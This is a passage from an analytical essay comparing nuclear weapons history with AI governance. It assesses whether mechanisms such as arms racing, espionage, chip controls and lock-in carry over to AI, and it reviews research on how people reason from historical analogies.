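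Historians have also written much less about the Soviet side, so Zaidi and Dafoe concentrate on the United States. This imbalance could distort the comparison between explanations. They describe American policy as a muddle of egos, rival departments and poor information, and Soviet policy as largely Stalin's personal decision. Stalin did hold far more power than Truman, but historians may also have found more muddle in Washington because they have studied it more closely.

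Some of the lessons go further than this evidence allows. In their summary, Zaidi and Dafoe write that secrecy "is likely to play" an important role in governing powerful technologies, but in their list of lessons they write that it "will play a central role". They also suggest looking to officials near retirement to support idealistic policies, partly because Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, argued for international control just before he retired in September 1945. But Stimson had also grown more worried about the bomb and less hopeful of winning Soviet concessions, which could explain his change of mind equally well. Zaidi and Dafoe call this only a "potential lesson", and they are more modest still in their conclusion, where they describe historical episodes as sources of "insight into mechanisms and dynamics" and examples of how politics *can* play out.

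### Lessons from states that gave up nuclear weapons

Diplomats who want nuclear disarmament also rely on a handful of cases. Egeland (2022), in *A theory of nuclear disarmament*, collected the precedents they cite and asked how closely each resembles the thing they hope for, which is an established nuclear power giving up its arsenal. In what he calls a hard case:

- the state dismantles its whole arsenal;
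- it has an active weapons industry and agencies with a stake in keeping the bomb;
- its public culture treats nuclear weapons as essential.

No past case meets all three conditions. South Africa built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them against the wishes of its military and nuclear establishment. But it did so in secret, so its leaders never had to challenge a public belief in the bomb. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up weapons they had inherited from the Soviet Union only a few years earlier, and lacked the full industry needed to maintain them.

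The most popular precedent, the American and Russian arms reductions, is also one of the weakest. Officials often cite these reductions as steps toward eliminating nuclear weapons, but Egeland argues that they do not fully meet any of the conditions. A government can cut its arsenal without questioning its need for one. For example, when President Obama signed New START in 2010, he promised to keep an effective nuclear deterrent. Britain's abolition of its slave trade in 1807 meets the conditions better than any arms treaty, because campaigners ended the whole trade despite wealthy interests and a culture that defended it.

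Officials also infer from the end of the Cold War that disarmament must wait until tensions ease. Egeland points out that this reasoning is partly circular, because people usually treat new arms agreements as the sign that tensions have eased. Sweden abandoned its weapons programme while the Soviet Union was greatly enlarging its arsenal. That single case is enough to refute the claim that states never choose nuclear restraint in threatening times, although Sweden had no bomb to give up.

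Egeland concludes that stigma, a widespread view that a weapon is shameful to own, is necessary for disarmament. He found it in all his cases of change, which is the right kind of evidence for a necessary condition. But there are few such cases, and most do not involve a state giving up nuclear weapons. They also cannot show how often stigma succeeds, because that would require including failed campaigns, such as the British movement that has opposed the country's nuclear weapons since the 1950s.

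### Existence and frequency

One well-documented case can establish that a mechanism exists. The best candidate from 1946 is the effect of secrecy on American bargaining. Groves controlled the information, better estimates of when the Soviets would have a bomb did not prevail, Truman expected a long monopoly, and Baruch's team saw little reason to compromise. Historians have evidence for each step, but it is weakest for the last, because Baruch might have been just as rigid if he had expected a Soviet bomb within four years. Even so, the case makes it plausible that secrecy inside a government can weaken its interest in an agreement.

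We can learn little from one case about how often this happens. If a mechanism appeared in the only case anyone has examined, its true frequency could, under Laplace's rule, lie anywhere between about 16 and 99 per cent. Even that range holds only if researchers picked the case at random, but they picked 1946 because it was so dramatic.

Secrecy might have the opposite effect in other cases. Zaidi and Dafoe note that it can protect cooperative gestures that a hostile public would punish, citing President Nixon's approach to China. An adviser on an AI treaty could therefore cite 1946 as a good reason to check whether leaders are hearing from experts who disagree about how far behind a rival is. To say whether secrecy would help or harm the talks overall, the adviser would need to know who was keeping what from whom.

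## Whether nuclear mechanisms operate in AI development

A mechanism found in nuclear history may not operate in AI, so each one has to be checked. People who argue about AI policy often rely on four such mechanisms, and events of 2025 and 2026 provide some evidence on each. In the verdicts below, a mechanism *holds* if there is good evidence of the same process in AI, *holds in part* if some of its steps or supporting conditions are present and others are missing, and *fails* if a necessary condition is absent. The verdict is *unknown* if the evidence cannot settle the matter.

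### Racing against a rival who is not racing

Sometimes a government believes that a dangerous rival is close to a decisive weapon, cannot check because the rival works in secret, and starts a crash programme of its own. This is a special case of the security dilemma in which the rival's programme is imaginary or much smaller than the government fears.

Germany began secret military research on fission in 1939. Physicists who had fled Europe, including Szilárd, were afraid that Hitler would get the bomb first, and Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt in August of that year. But in 1942 German officials decided against a crash programme. They expected a bomb to come too late to affect the war, and they needed the labour and materials for other weapons. That same year, the United States began spending heavily on its own bomb.

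Einstein's letter did less to cause this than people often suppose. It led to a government committee on uranium, but Katja Grace's study found little sign that the committee caused the later acceleration, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary, *New report* (2015). According to Ord, the committee's head filed away a British report on the bomb without showing it to the scientists. The physicist Mark Oliphant then flew over from Britain to find out why nobody had replied, and persuaded American colleagues to press for a much larger effort. Fear of Germany was a main motive for both the British and American programmes, but it led to large-scale spending only once there was new technical evidence.

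Ord is surprised that the two countries spied so little on the German programme. By late 1944 American intelligence had learned that Germany would not have a bomb in time, but work on the American bomb continued. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist who resigned for that reason.

In the late 1950s American analysts expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by about 1961. Khrushchev encouraged this belief in a "missile gap" by boasting that Soviet factories turned out missiles like sausages. Daniel Ellsberg, then a RAND analyst, thought he was helping to prevent a surprise attack. He later recalled learning in 1961 that the Soviet Union had four such missiles, while the United States had about forty. The United States kept building, and by 1967 it had deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

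These two cases show that a race can be based on a mistake, but not how often this happens, because people who collect such cases are looking for mistakes. The Soviet bomb programme after 1945, by contrast, was real, and American officials underestimated it.

The mechanism needs three supporting conditions:

- The rival can hide how much it is doing.
- The government thinks that coming second would be disastrous.
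- It would not have made the same effort without the mistaken belief.

Fear of coming second is common in Washington, where a congressional commission has proposed a Manhattan Project for general intelligence and the president has described a race for dominance. American companies are open about their aims, and Meta named a laboratory after superintelligence in 2025. In China, the head of Alibaba called superintelligence the ultimate goal in September 2025. But the Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for how widely people and businesses will use AI by 2027 and 2030, and gives no date for building general intelligence.

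Companies in both countries are competing to build very capable AI. It is much less clear whether the Chinese state has a crash programme, or would start one if it thought the United States had one. Official language is a poor guide to what a country has. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), a press release about smuggled Nvidia servers, calls them "Super Intelligence Technology". An analyst in Beijing who took that phrase literally would badly misjudge U.S. capabilities.

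AI projects are probably harder to hide than the German programme was. Satellites can photograph large data centres, and anyone can test the models that companies release. This affects how much a government can learn from finding nothing. Suppose an analyst thinks there is an even chance that a rival has a secret crash programme, then looks for one and sees no sign of it. If such a programme would escape notice 80 per cent of the time, the probability that it exists falls only to

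0.8 / (0.8 + 1), or about 44 per cent.

If a secret programme would escape notice 20 per cent of the time, finding no sign of one lowers the probability that it exists from 50 per cent to 0.2 / (0.2 + 1), or about 17 per cent. But satellite images can't show what a data centre is being used to train, and companies have stronger models than those they release.

The last condition is the most doubtful. In 1942 only a government would pay for a bomb, but investors are already paying for AI and American companies are racing each other, so learning that China was not racing might slow American AI very little. It could still affect regulation, because officials who fear China have a reason to reject rules that would slow American companies. The verdict is **unknown** without better evidence of what Beijing intends and how much fear of China affects American decisions.

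### Leakage despite secrecy

Ord's study indicates how much the Soviet Union learned from its spies. In 1944 the head of the Soviet bomb programme noted that the latest documents he had reviewed came to about 3,000 pages. A spy in London had sent Moscow a summary of the British report by September 1941, at about the time American scientists learned of it. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years. Ord estimates that breakthroughs leaked after roughly two months to two years.

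Secrecy also revealed information. Soviet scientists guessed that the United States was working on a bomb because the names of leading physicists had disappeared from the journals. In August 1945 the American government published an official account of the project, then removed a sentence about a reactor problem from the second release. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and realised that the problem was important.

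But rivals sometimes missed published research. American physicists published the discovery of neptunium, a step towards plutonium, in June 1940. The Soviet programme overlooked it for three years, until its spies reported on plutonium.

Ord acknowledges that only the Soviet Union spied this successfully. It already had extensive spy networks, many of its sources believed in communism, and it was an ally of the countries it spied on. He still expects spying to work well for those who try it.

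Szilárd had tried to prevent leaks before governments were much involved. He patented the chain reaction in 1934 and had the patent kept secret. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Weart reconstructs the larger campaign that followed in 1939. Szilárd and his friends asked physicists in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark not to publish results that might help someone build a bomb. Authors would still send papers to journals to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the four countries would exchange manuscripts privately.

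Enrico Fermi's first response was "Nuts!", though he agreed to accept a majority decision. Leading British physicists supported the plan. In Paris, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and his team refused. They believed in open science, doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement, and worried that they would lose credit and then funding if others published first. An American press release had also misled them into thinking that someone else had already made their discovery. On 22 April 1939 they published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. The British and German governments began supporting research soon afterwards.

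A voluntary agreement of this kind is fragile because a single publication can break it. If each of ten laboratories independently has a 90 per cent chance of staying silent, the chance that all ten do is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. But the campaign eventually worked within the United States. In mid-1940, as France was falling, the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journals to send papers on fission to a committee that withheld the sensitive ones.

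The effect of this secrecy is uncertain. Fermi had found that graphite absorbs few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor, and Szilárd got the result withheld from publication. German scientists concluded the opposite and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's figure might have changed the course of the war.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute this. They recalculated the wartime measurements and found that the German graphite did absorb neutrons nearly twice as readily as the purest American graphite, because it contained more boron. American manufacturers had an exceptionally pure raw material, while German imports of American petroleum coke had stopped in January 1940. A German physicist detected the boron in 1941 without Fermi's help. On this account,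 Germany lacked pure graphite more than it lacked information. Grace similarly concludes that Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German project but may have mattered little, because the project fell far behind for other reasons.

There is good evidence that AI secrets leak too. In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China. The larger dispute of 2026 is about *distillation*, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Next Web reported that in September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale". Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. Chinese officials have reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

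A company can distil a rival's model by signing up as a customer and training its own model on the answers, whereas a spy has to get inside the organisation. The Manhattan Project could hide its work in the desert because it wasn't selling a product. An AI company can limit suspicious accounts, but it makes its money by selling the answers that a rival would train on. Distillation also yields something different from spying, because the rival can imitate much of the stronger model's behaviour without learning how the company built it.

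It is hard to say how much leakage helps. Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones, but a small gap doesn't prove copying, because researchers can reach the same idea independently. Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all realised within about a week of hearing about fission that a chain reaction might be possible. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (Reuters, 2026) quotes an American official who said Washington saw distillation as the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

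The mechanism holds in AI development, because rivals do obtain valuable information that AI companies try to protect. But Ord's range of two months to two years describes the 1940s, and there is no good reason to use it as a forecast for AI.

### Controlling and inspecting scarce inputs

If a dangerous technology requires a scarce input, suppliers can refuse to sell that input and inspectors can track it. In the Manhattan Project, enriching uranium took about 60 per cent of the budget. By the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade uranium ore, according to Ord. This hindered the Soviet Union, which got its first plutonium reactor about a year sooner because of uranium captured in Germany. The two allies gained time, but they could not have kept control for long because low-grade ore is common.

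Girish Sastry and co-authors, whose 2024 study Hatz reviews, want governments to control AI chips for similar reasons, but they also describe how chips differ from uranium. Chips are harder to detect because they give off no radiation. Controls on chips may also achieve less once a developer releases a trained model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

In December 2026, prosecutors in New York described how suppliers' controls can break down. They charged a Chinese electronics executive with conspiring with two men, first charged in March, to send servers containing Nvidia technology to China. PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reports that the executive was working on behalf of the company Megaspeed. The group allegedly used replica servers to pass American inspections after the real ones had left for China, according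 to the Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), an AFP report.

If the allegation is true, it matters for inspection as well as trade. A dummy server may look like a real one, so inspectors would need to do more than count servers. They could, for example, give each server a calculation that only the real chips could finish in time.

The controls have probably still made chips scarcer and more expensive in China, since nobody would go to such trouble for chips that were easy to buy there. The case does not show what share of China's chips are smuggled, because prosecutors know only about the shipments they have discovered.

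Inspecting chips under a treaty would be a different task, because the countries being inspected would have agreed to it. In a 2023 study that Hatz also reviews, Mauricio Baker argues that verifying an AI treaty could become no harder than the nuclear verification problems governments have already solved, if inspectors concentrate on chips and researchers develop the methods in advance.

Daley (2026) is more cautious in *Proving the Negative*. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but inspectors who came to check might also spy. The two sides never agreed, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

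A hypothetical example shows why the number of inspections mattered. Suppose there are 20 unexplained tremors in a year and inspectors choose at random which to visit. If four of the tremors are secret tests, three visits have about a 51 per cent chance of catching at least one, and seven visits have about an 85 per cent chance. If only one is a secret test, the chances fall to 15 and 35 per cent. A state developing a new warhead usually needs several tests, but one very large AI training run might be enough to produce a dangerous model. Inspectors might therefore need more access for AI than for nuclear tests. The length of the run would help them, since a large training run can last for months, while an explosion is over in an instant.

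Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a certain size. Each would get a warning of the other's large runs, and neither would have to stop building AI. Data centres would keep records that are hard to falsify, and chips might use cryptography to confirm how they had been used without revealing the details of the training.

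He worries that more access for inspectors reassures the other side but exposes secrets. Governments then restrict access to protect those secrets, which leaves more doubt about cheating, and opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more access. Better AI tools don't remove this difficulty, because they help inspectors work out things they were never meant to know as well as spot violations.

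Daley calls the comparison with arms control "methodological, not strategic". It helps negotiators ask what inspectors must see and what else the inspectors would learn, but it does not show that the two countries want an agreement. A state that expects a small lead to become permanent has little reason to warn its rival.

The mechanism partly works for AI. Withholding chips can slow a rival, and inspectors could probably monitor chips that a state has declared. No one has yet shown that inspectors could reliably find undeclared chips, and neither measure can recover a model after its release.

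### Lock-in after adoption

Governments might be able to control a dangerous technology early on but fail to see the danger until they depend on it. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (*European Journal of International Relations*, 2026) uses this problem to explain why states built nuclear weapons and still have them.

When the bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it threatened humanity's survival. Many scientists and some politicians wanted international control, but Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognised the danger, armed forces and alliances had come to rely on the weapons, and giving them up had become difficult.

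The article also describes a tradeoff that nuclear weapons seem to involve. Many people think they make major wars rarer but make the worst war far more destructive. Each generation gets the benefit and leaves most of the risk to later ones. If the chance of nuclear war is 0.5 per cent a year, it is about 2 per cent over a president's four-year term, which is easy to put off worrying about. Over a century it is about 39 per cent (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). Surveys have found that many Americans and Russians think a nuclear war could well kill them, but most do not list it among their country's biggest problems.

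A simpler explanation is that states keep the bomb because their rivals have it. The two explanations are hard to separate, since an alliance depends on nuclear weapons partly because of a rival's arsenal. South Africa gave up its weapons, which shows that lock-in is not absolute, but no other country relied on them for protection.

The author suggests only that the argument may apply to AI, and is more confident that it applies to climate engineering. The author doubts the common view that superintelligence is a danger humanity has to get through once, after which a safe system would stay safe. Making AI safe may be a long and messy process, and a solution that works for one system may not work for the next. If so, each new system might add a small risk that looks acceptable by itself, as each year of nuclear deterrence does.

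The first part of the mechanism is clearly present in AI. Governments disagree about the danger, and more than a billion people already use the technology. The bargain is a weaker match, because most people use AI for convenience or profit, not to prevent a catastrophe. Cybersecurity is closer to the nuclear case, because defenders want powerful AI to stop frequent attacks even though the same ability could make a rare attack much worse.

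The strength of lock-in also depends on whether it applies to a single model, an ability or AI as a whole. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model in August 2025, so many users complained that the company quickly restored it for paying customers. It still retired the model from ChatGPT the following February. This suggests that a company can withdraw a popular model if it has a good replacement. It would be far harder to give up AI altogether, or a dangerous ability that every competing model had.

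The political scientist Florian Rabitz gives another reason why timing is difficult. When a technology is new, states are uncertain about its effects and have very unequal abilities to develop it, so they struggle to agree on strong international rules. These obstacles shrink over time, but by then lock-in limits what an agreement can change. The best opportunity may therefore come in between, though it is hard to recognise at the time.

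Lock-in **holds in part** for AI. People are adopting AI before they agree on its dangers, but no government has yet tried to remove a widely used system because it was too dangerous. The decisive step, in which wide use makes a system hard to remove, is therefore untested.

### When the same mechanism gives a different result

New evidence could change each verdict:

| Mechanism | Verdict | What could change it |
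|---|---|---|
| Racing on a mistaken belief | Unknown | Reliable evidence of whether Beijing has a crash programme, and of what Washington would do if it did not |
| Leakage despite secrecy | Holds | Leading developers keeping important advances from their rivals for years |
| Controlling and inspecting inputs | Holds in part | A trial in which inspectors find hidden chips and undeclared training runs |
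| Lock-in after adoption | Holds in part | A government's attempt to withdraw a dangerous system that many people rely on |

The conclusion about leakage is the clearest, partly because the claim is only that rivals will learn something valuable, with no estimate of how much or how soon. A claim that AI secrets leak within two years would be more useful to a policymaker, but the nuclear evidence can't support it.

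The same mechanism may have different results in nuclear and AI development. Soviet scientists who had detailed plans of the American bomb still needed mines, reactors and years of work. Someone who stole a model's weights could run the model the same day if they had enough chips, so such a theft could remove a lead much faster than Soviet spying did. A stolen training method would be less useful to a rival without the computing power to apply it.

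Smuggling might weaken controls on AI chips less than it weakens controls on uranium. Smuggled uranium will still be usable in thirty years, but chips fall behind newer ones within a few years. A supplier that keeps improving its chips could therefore keep its lead despite some smuggling. It would lose that lead if a rival learned to make equally good chips.

The mechanisms can also affect one another. Leaks are a danger to whoever owns the secret, but they can correct a mistaken belief about a race. If more had leaked out of Germany in 1942, some of the physicists might have refused to work on the American bomb. Chip controls could make beliefs about a race less accurate, because buyers who obtain chips illegally have to hide them, which makes it harder for the US government to judge how much computing power China has. A government that tightens its controls may therefore need to spend more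 on finding out what its rival is building.

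## Whether people separate mechanism from outcome in practice

People have to notice a mechanism in nuclear history before they can apply it to AI. Since about 1980, psychologists have tested how well people notice mechanisms, usually by giving them one case and then seeing how they interpret a second.

### The general and the tumour

The best-known tests use a puzzle devised by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has a stomach tumour that surgeons cannot remove. Strong rays would destroy both the tumour and the healthy tissue in their path, while weak rays would harm neither. One solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at the same time.

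Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave students a story with the same structure. A general wants to capture a fortress, but mines on the roads will blow up any large force. He divides his army into small groups, which converge on the fortress along different roads. In one experiment, 76 per cent of the 47 students who read the story with a hint to use it proposed converging rays, compared with 8 per cent of the 50 students without a story.

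In another experiment, students memorised the general's story along with two irrelevant ones. When the researchers hinted that one of the stories might help, 11 of 12 students solved the puzzle. Without the hint, 3 of 15 did, and probably only one of those three had noticed the connection. Both groups remembered the story equally well, so most of the second group knew the mechanism but didn't think to use it.

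People find it easier to think of a past case when it looks like the present one. Holyoak and Kyunghee Koh wrote a story in which several weak lasers mend the filament inside a fragile light bulb. Most people who read it solved the tumour puzzle without a hint, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989). Both problems involve rays and something delicate. Similarly, people who worry about AI may think of the atomic bomb because both are alarming inventions, whether or not they share a mechanism.

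Two smaller results are just as relevant to AI policy. In one version of the story, the general digs a tunnel under the mines. The equivalent for the patient is to cut a path to the tumour, which the puzzle rules out. Eight of the ten students who read this version suggested it anyway, compared with five of the ten who read no story. The count includes ideas that students later rejected, so it shows what came to mind, not what they would have done. Even a good analogy can also narrow the search for other answers. Students who had read the original story proposed an average of 1.2 alternatives to converging rays, compared with 2.1 for those who read no story.

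### Irrelevant reminders of Munich and Vietnam

The psychologist Thomas Gilovich tested whether trivial details could change a policy recommendation. In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), he gave students an invented crisis in which an aggressive country threatened a small democratic neighbour, and asked what the United States should do.

All the students read the same strategic facts, but some read that refugees were fleeing in boxcars and that officials held the briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. Others read about refugees in small boats and a briefing in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the secretary of state during the Vietnam War. Students who read the reminders of the Second World War recommended stronger intervention, although a building's name has no bearing on whether intervention will work. They did not rate the crisis as more like that war than the other students did, so they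 were probably unaware of the influence.

The students had little other information, and a real official would have far more. Still, some phrases in the AI debate could act as reminders of this kind. "Manhattan Project 2" brings to mind a success and "AI Hiroshima" a catastrophe, even though the Manhattan Project built the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima.

### Casting the Gulf War

People reason much better about structure when someone gives them the comparison. During the 1991 Gulf War, many American politicians compared Saddam Hussein to Hitler. In *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?*, Spellman and Holyoak (1992) asked 122 students to complete the comparison during the first two days of the war. President Bush could be matched with Roosevelt or Churchill, and the United States with Britain or with itself during World War II.

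Of the 42 students who gave a usable set of answers, 34 (81 per cent) kept leader and country together, so that those who chose Churchill usually chose Britain too. Another 76 students first read one of four short, accurate histories of the Second World War, which emphasised different leaders and countries. Of the 50 who gave clear answers, 88 per cent kept the pair together, and they mostly did so even when the history emphasised one country's leader alongside a different country. In those cases they tended to pick the leader the history emphasised and then match the country to him.

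So readers look for a consistent set of roles, and a writer can influence which set they choose without saying anything false. A briefing on the 1946 negotiations could focus on Baruch's terms or on Stalin's bomb programme, and that choice might change which roles readers give today's governments. Matching roles is only the first step in comparing two cases. The students did not have to say whether the causes at work in 1939 were also at work in 1991, and many of the 80 whom the researchers left out could not suggest any match for Bush.

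### From a lesson to a prediction

*When History Seems to Repeat Itself* (Ghilani, Luminet and Klein, 2022) came closer to testing whether people transfer a causal claim. In its first two experiments, on the nuclear agreement with Iran, participants read either that harsh treatment of Germany at Versailles in 1919 had helped cause the Second World War or that appeasement at Munich had. They then read an invented news article describing American policy towards Iran as either uncompromising or conciliatory, and estimated how likely Iran was to use its nuclear programme for peaceful or military purposes.

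If people transfer the lesson, those who read about Versailles should worry more about an uncompromising policy, and those who read about Munich should worry more about a conciliatory one. The results from 132 students, mostly Belgian, partly fit this pattern. On a scale from −100 (military use) to 100 (peaceful use), the Versailles group's average was about 20 points lower for the uncompromising policy than for the conciliatory one, while the Munich group's was about 4 points higher. But in a repeat with 392 British adults, both groups were 6 or 7 points more pessimistic about the uncompromising policy, so it made almost no difference which event they had read about.

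Across all four experiments, the average effect was a tiny 0.08 standard deviations. It rose to 0.24 for people who knew less than average about the current situation. One paragraph of history therefore does little to change the forecasts of people who already know something about the subject.

Leaders may get more from an analogy when they use it to defend a decision. *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024) reports three survey experiments with 4,444 Americans. The share who thought a president had chosen the best strategy was 7.4 percentage points higher when he cited a historical analogy than when he cited none. Analogies worked better than appeals to gut feeling but no better than other reasoned justifications, such as an expert's assessment.

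### American decisions on Vietnam

Officials might use analogies in the same way, to sell decisions they have already made for other reasons. The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong examined this possibility in *Analogies at War* (1992), using declassified documents and interviews with former officials. He studied how President Johnson's government decided in 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send ground troops to the South.

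Officials compared Vietnam to Munich, to the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954 and, most influentially in Khong's view, to the Korean War. He argued that the comparisons helped them define the situation, judge the stakes, find a response, and estimate each option's chance of success, morality and dangers. They took from Korea, for example, the idea that a communist North was attacking its southern neighbour and that American troops could stop it. They also remembered that China had entered the Korean War in 1950 as American forces approached its border.

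Khong's best evidence concerns the choice between different ways of escalating. In late 1964 officials considered continuing as before, bombing heavily at once, or increasing the bombing gradually. A general wish to stop communism would have been a reason for either kind of bombing, but the memory of Chinese intervention in Korea was a reason to prefer the gradual kind, which Johnson chose. In July 1965 he sent a large ground force but refused to call up the reserves. Khong attributes this refusal partly to fear of provoking China as well.

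Officials also argued about analogies in secret, when they had no public to persuade. In October 1964 George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, wrote a memo listing how South Vietnam differed from Korea. In Korea in 1950, the United States had a United Nations mandate, many allies, a stable government to defend and an obvious invasion across a border. In 1965 Ball warned that the Americans could fail as the French had. The national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, replied in a memo that France had been fighting a colonial war with a divided public at home.

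This is good evidence that the comparisons influenced decisions, but officials also have to persuade each other in private. Johnson also had reasons to fear China that did not depend on the Korean War, since China bordered North Vietnam and had just tested a nuclear weapon. He might have chosen gradual bombing even without the Korean precedent.

Officials took both an outcome and a mechanism from Korea. The outcome was that American troops could save a southern state, and most officials applied it to Vietnam despite Ball's list of missing conditions. The mechanism was that China would fight if American forces threatened its border, and its main conditions were still present. China did send anti-aircraft and engineering troops to North Vietnam, but its infantry never fought the Americans in the South, which may or may not have been because of Johnson's caution. Either way, the same officials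 reasoned carelessly about the outcome and fairly carefully about the mechanism.

### From students to specialists

Researchers who write about AI have months to choose a precedent and colleagues who can object to it. Hafner-Burton, Hughes and Victor, in *The Cognitive Revolution and the Political Psychology of Elite Decision Making*, point out that nearly all the experimental evidence comes from university students, and that highly experienced decision-makers are more likely to behave rationally. E-International Relations' *History, Learning, and International Relations* notes that the biases psychologists have documented are "far from ubiquitous" and that people sometimes search carefully.

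The task also affects how much people rely on surface likeness. Kevin Dunbar and Isabelle Blanchette found that people rely on it less when they invent their own analogies than when they have to recall a story an experimenter gave them. A scholar looking for precedents for AI inspections is doing something closer to inventing an analogy.

However, knowledge did not protect Johnson's advisers, who knew a great deal about Korea. Gilovich found that irrelevant similarities also swayed sportswriters and football coaches when they judged young players. Specialists may also have a proposal to defend, as some of the writers Hatz reviewed did, and can then use their expertise to find a more persuasive precedent instead of a better one.

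Direct evidence about AI is scarce. In *From Tools to Thieves* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues asked Americans for metaphors for AI and collected more than 12,000 responses over a year. The metaphors helped to predict how much people trusted AI and how willing they were to use it. But people who already trust AI may choose friendlier metaphors, and trusting a product is different from supporting a treaty. There seems to be no published experiment in which AI policy specialists read different nuclear precedents and then made recommendations. The laboratory results are therefore a good reason to check how a specialist chose a precedent, but they don't show how often specialists choose badly.

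### Comparing several cases

The remedy with the most experimental support is to compare two cases before turning to a third. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, gave students the general's story and another about a fire chief who has people throw buckets of water at a blaze from all sides. Of the students who wrote down how the stories were alike, 47 per cent solved the tumour puzzle without a hint, compared with 16 per cent of those who read and summarised both stories but did not compare them.

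The benefit largely disappeared when students spent half an hour on an unrelated questionnaire before seeing the puzzle. Of those who had compared the stories, 11 per cent solved it unprompted, against 10 per cent of those who had not compared them. In later experiments the researchers restored some of the benefit, even after a week's delay, by using three stories, asking detailed questions about the solution and rewording the puzzle to stress what it had in common with the stories.

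Comparing cases also helps with a more practical skill, negotiation. In a 1999 study, Jeffrey Loewenstein, Leigh Thompson and Dedre Gentner taught management students about contingent contracts, in which two sides who disagree about the future let the terms depend on what happens. Students who compared two example cases were nearly three times as likely to use such a contract in a later negotiation as students who studied the same cases separately. Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson (2003), in *Learning and Transfer*, again found a marked advantage for comparison, this time among novices. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) called comparison the best-established way to help people transfer relations from one case to another.

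In all these experiments, the researchers picked cases that shared a useful principle. Someone who compares the Baruch Plan with the NPT has no guarantee that the two share one, and may find a pattern that is only a coincidence.

### Neustadt and May's lists

According to Blair and colleagues, the historian Ernest May concluded in 1973 that policymakers tend to rely on the first comparison that comes to mind without testing whether it fits. He and the political scientist Richard Neustadt later taught officials to slow down. Their book *Thinking in Time* (1986) recommends sorting what one believes about the present situation into what is *known*, *unclear* and *presumed* before listing the tempting precedent's *likenesses* to the present and *differences* from it.

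One of their examples is the swine flu scare of 1976. Several soldiers at an army base in New Jersey caught the virus and one died. Officials remembered the pandemic of 1918, and President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. The pandemic never came, and more than 40 million people had the vaccine before the government stopped the programme, after reports that it could cause a paralysing illness. Officials knew that the virus had infected soldiers at one base, but it was unclear whether it would spread, and they only presumed that it would be as deadly as in 1918.

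Neustadt and May also recommend a question that Russell Alexander, a member of the government's advisory panel, asked at the time: what new evidence would make the government change its mind and stockpile the vaccine instead of using it? His colleagues gave him no proper answer.

The lists have weaker support than comparing cases does. Neustadt and May chose their examples knowing how each had turned out, so they could easily see which presumption should have worried people. The closest thing to a trial is Green and Armstrong's forecasting experiment, in which experts also listed similarities and differences. But the final forecasts came from a mechanical rule, so the lists may not have caused the gain in accuracy.

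### "A Manhattan Project for AI"

The lists take only a few minutes to apply. For the American commission's proposal of a Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, they might begin like this:

| Known | Unclear | Presumed |
|---|---|---|
| Investors are already paying for very large data centres | Whether the Chinese state has a crash programme | Government support would bring general intelligence much sooner |
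| Companies in both countries are competing to build very capable AI | How anyone would recognise general intelligence | The first country to build it could control it and keep its lead |

The similarities to the 1940s include fear of a rival and a huge demand for electricity and specialised equipment. The differences are mostly about the goal. By the time the United States committed to building a bomb, physicists could estimate how much uranium it would need, and a test would show whether it worked. Nobody can say how much computing power general intelligence requires. A bomb has also done its job once it explodes, whereas the builders of a general intelligence would have to keep it under control after it was built.

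The exercise separates two claims that the phrase combines, one about an outcome and one about a mechanism. The outcome is that the government set up a crash programme and had a bomb three years later. The mechanism is that officials gave the project priority for scarce materials and paid for several methods of producing bomb fuel at once, because they did not know which would work. The commission's request for a defence rating copies part of this mechanism. The rating would help if shortages of chips or power are holding developers back, but would do little if they lack ideas. Alexander's question is also useful here, because the commission could say in advance what evidence about shortages, or about China, would make the programme unnecessary.

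A second case shows that the Manhattan Project's success depended partly on having a single customer. In November 1973, during the Arab oil embargo, President Nixon called on Americans to become independent of foreign energy by the end of the decade "with the determination of the Manhattan Project", but in 1980 imports still supplied more than a third of the country's oil. The wartime government was the only customer for the bomb and would pay almost any price, whereas millions of drivers and companies chose their own fuel. A state programme to build a single AI system would resemble the bomb project in this respect. The Genesis Mission, President Trump's programme to speed up research with AI, is closer to Nixon's, because many of its discoveries will matter only if companies find them worth using.

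## Whether the choice of level decides which causes are found

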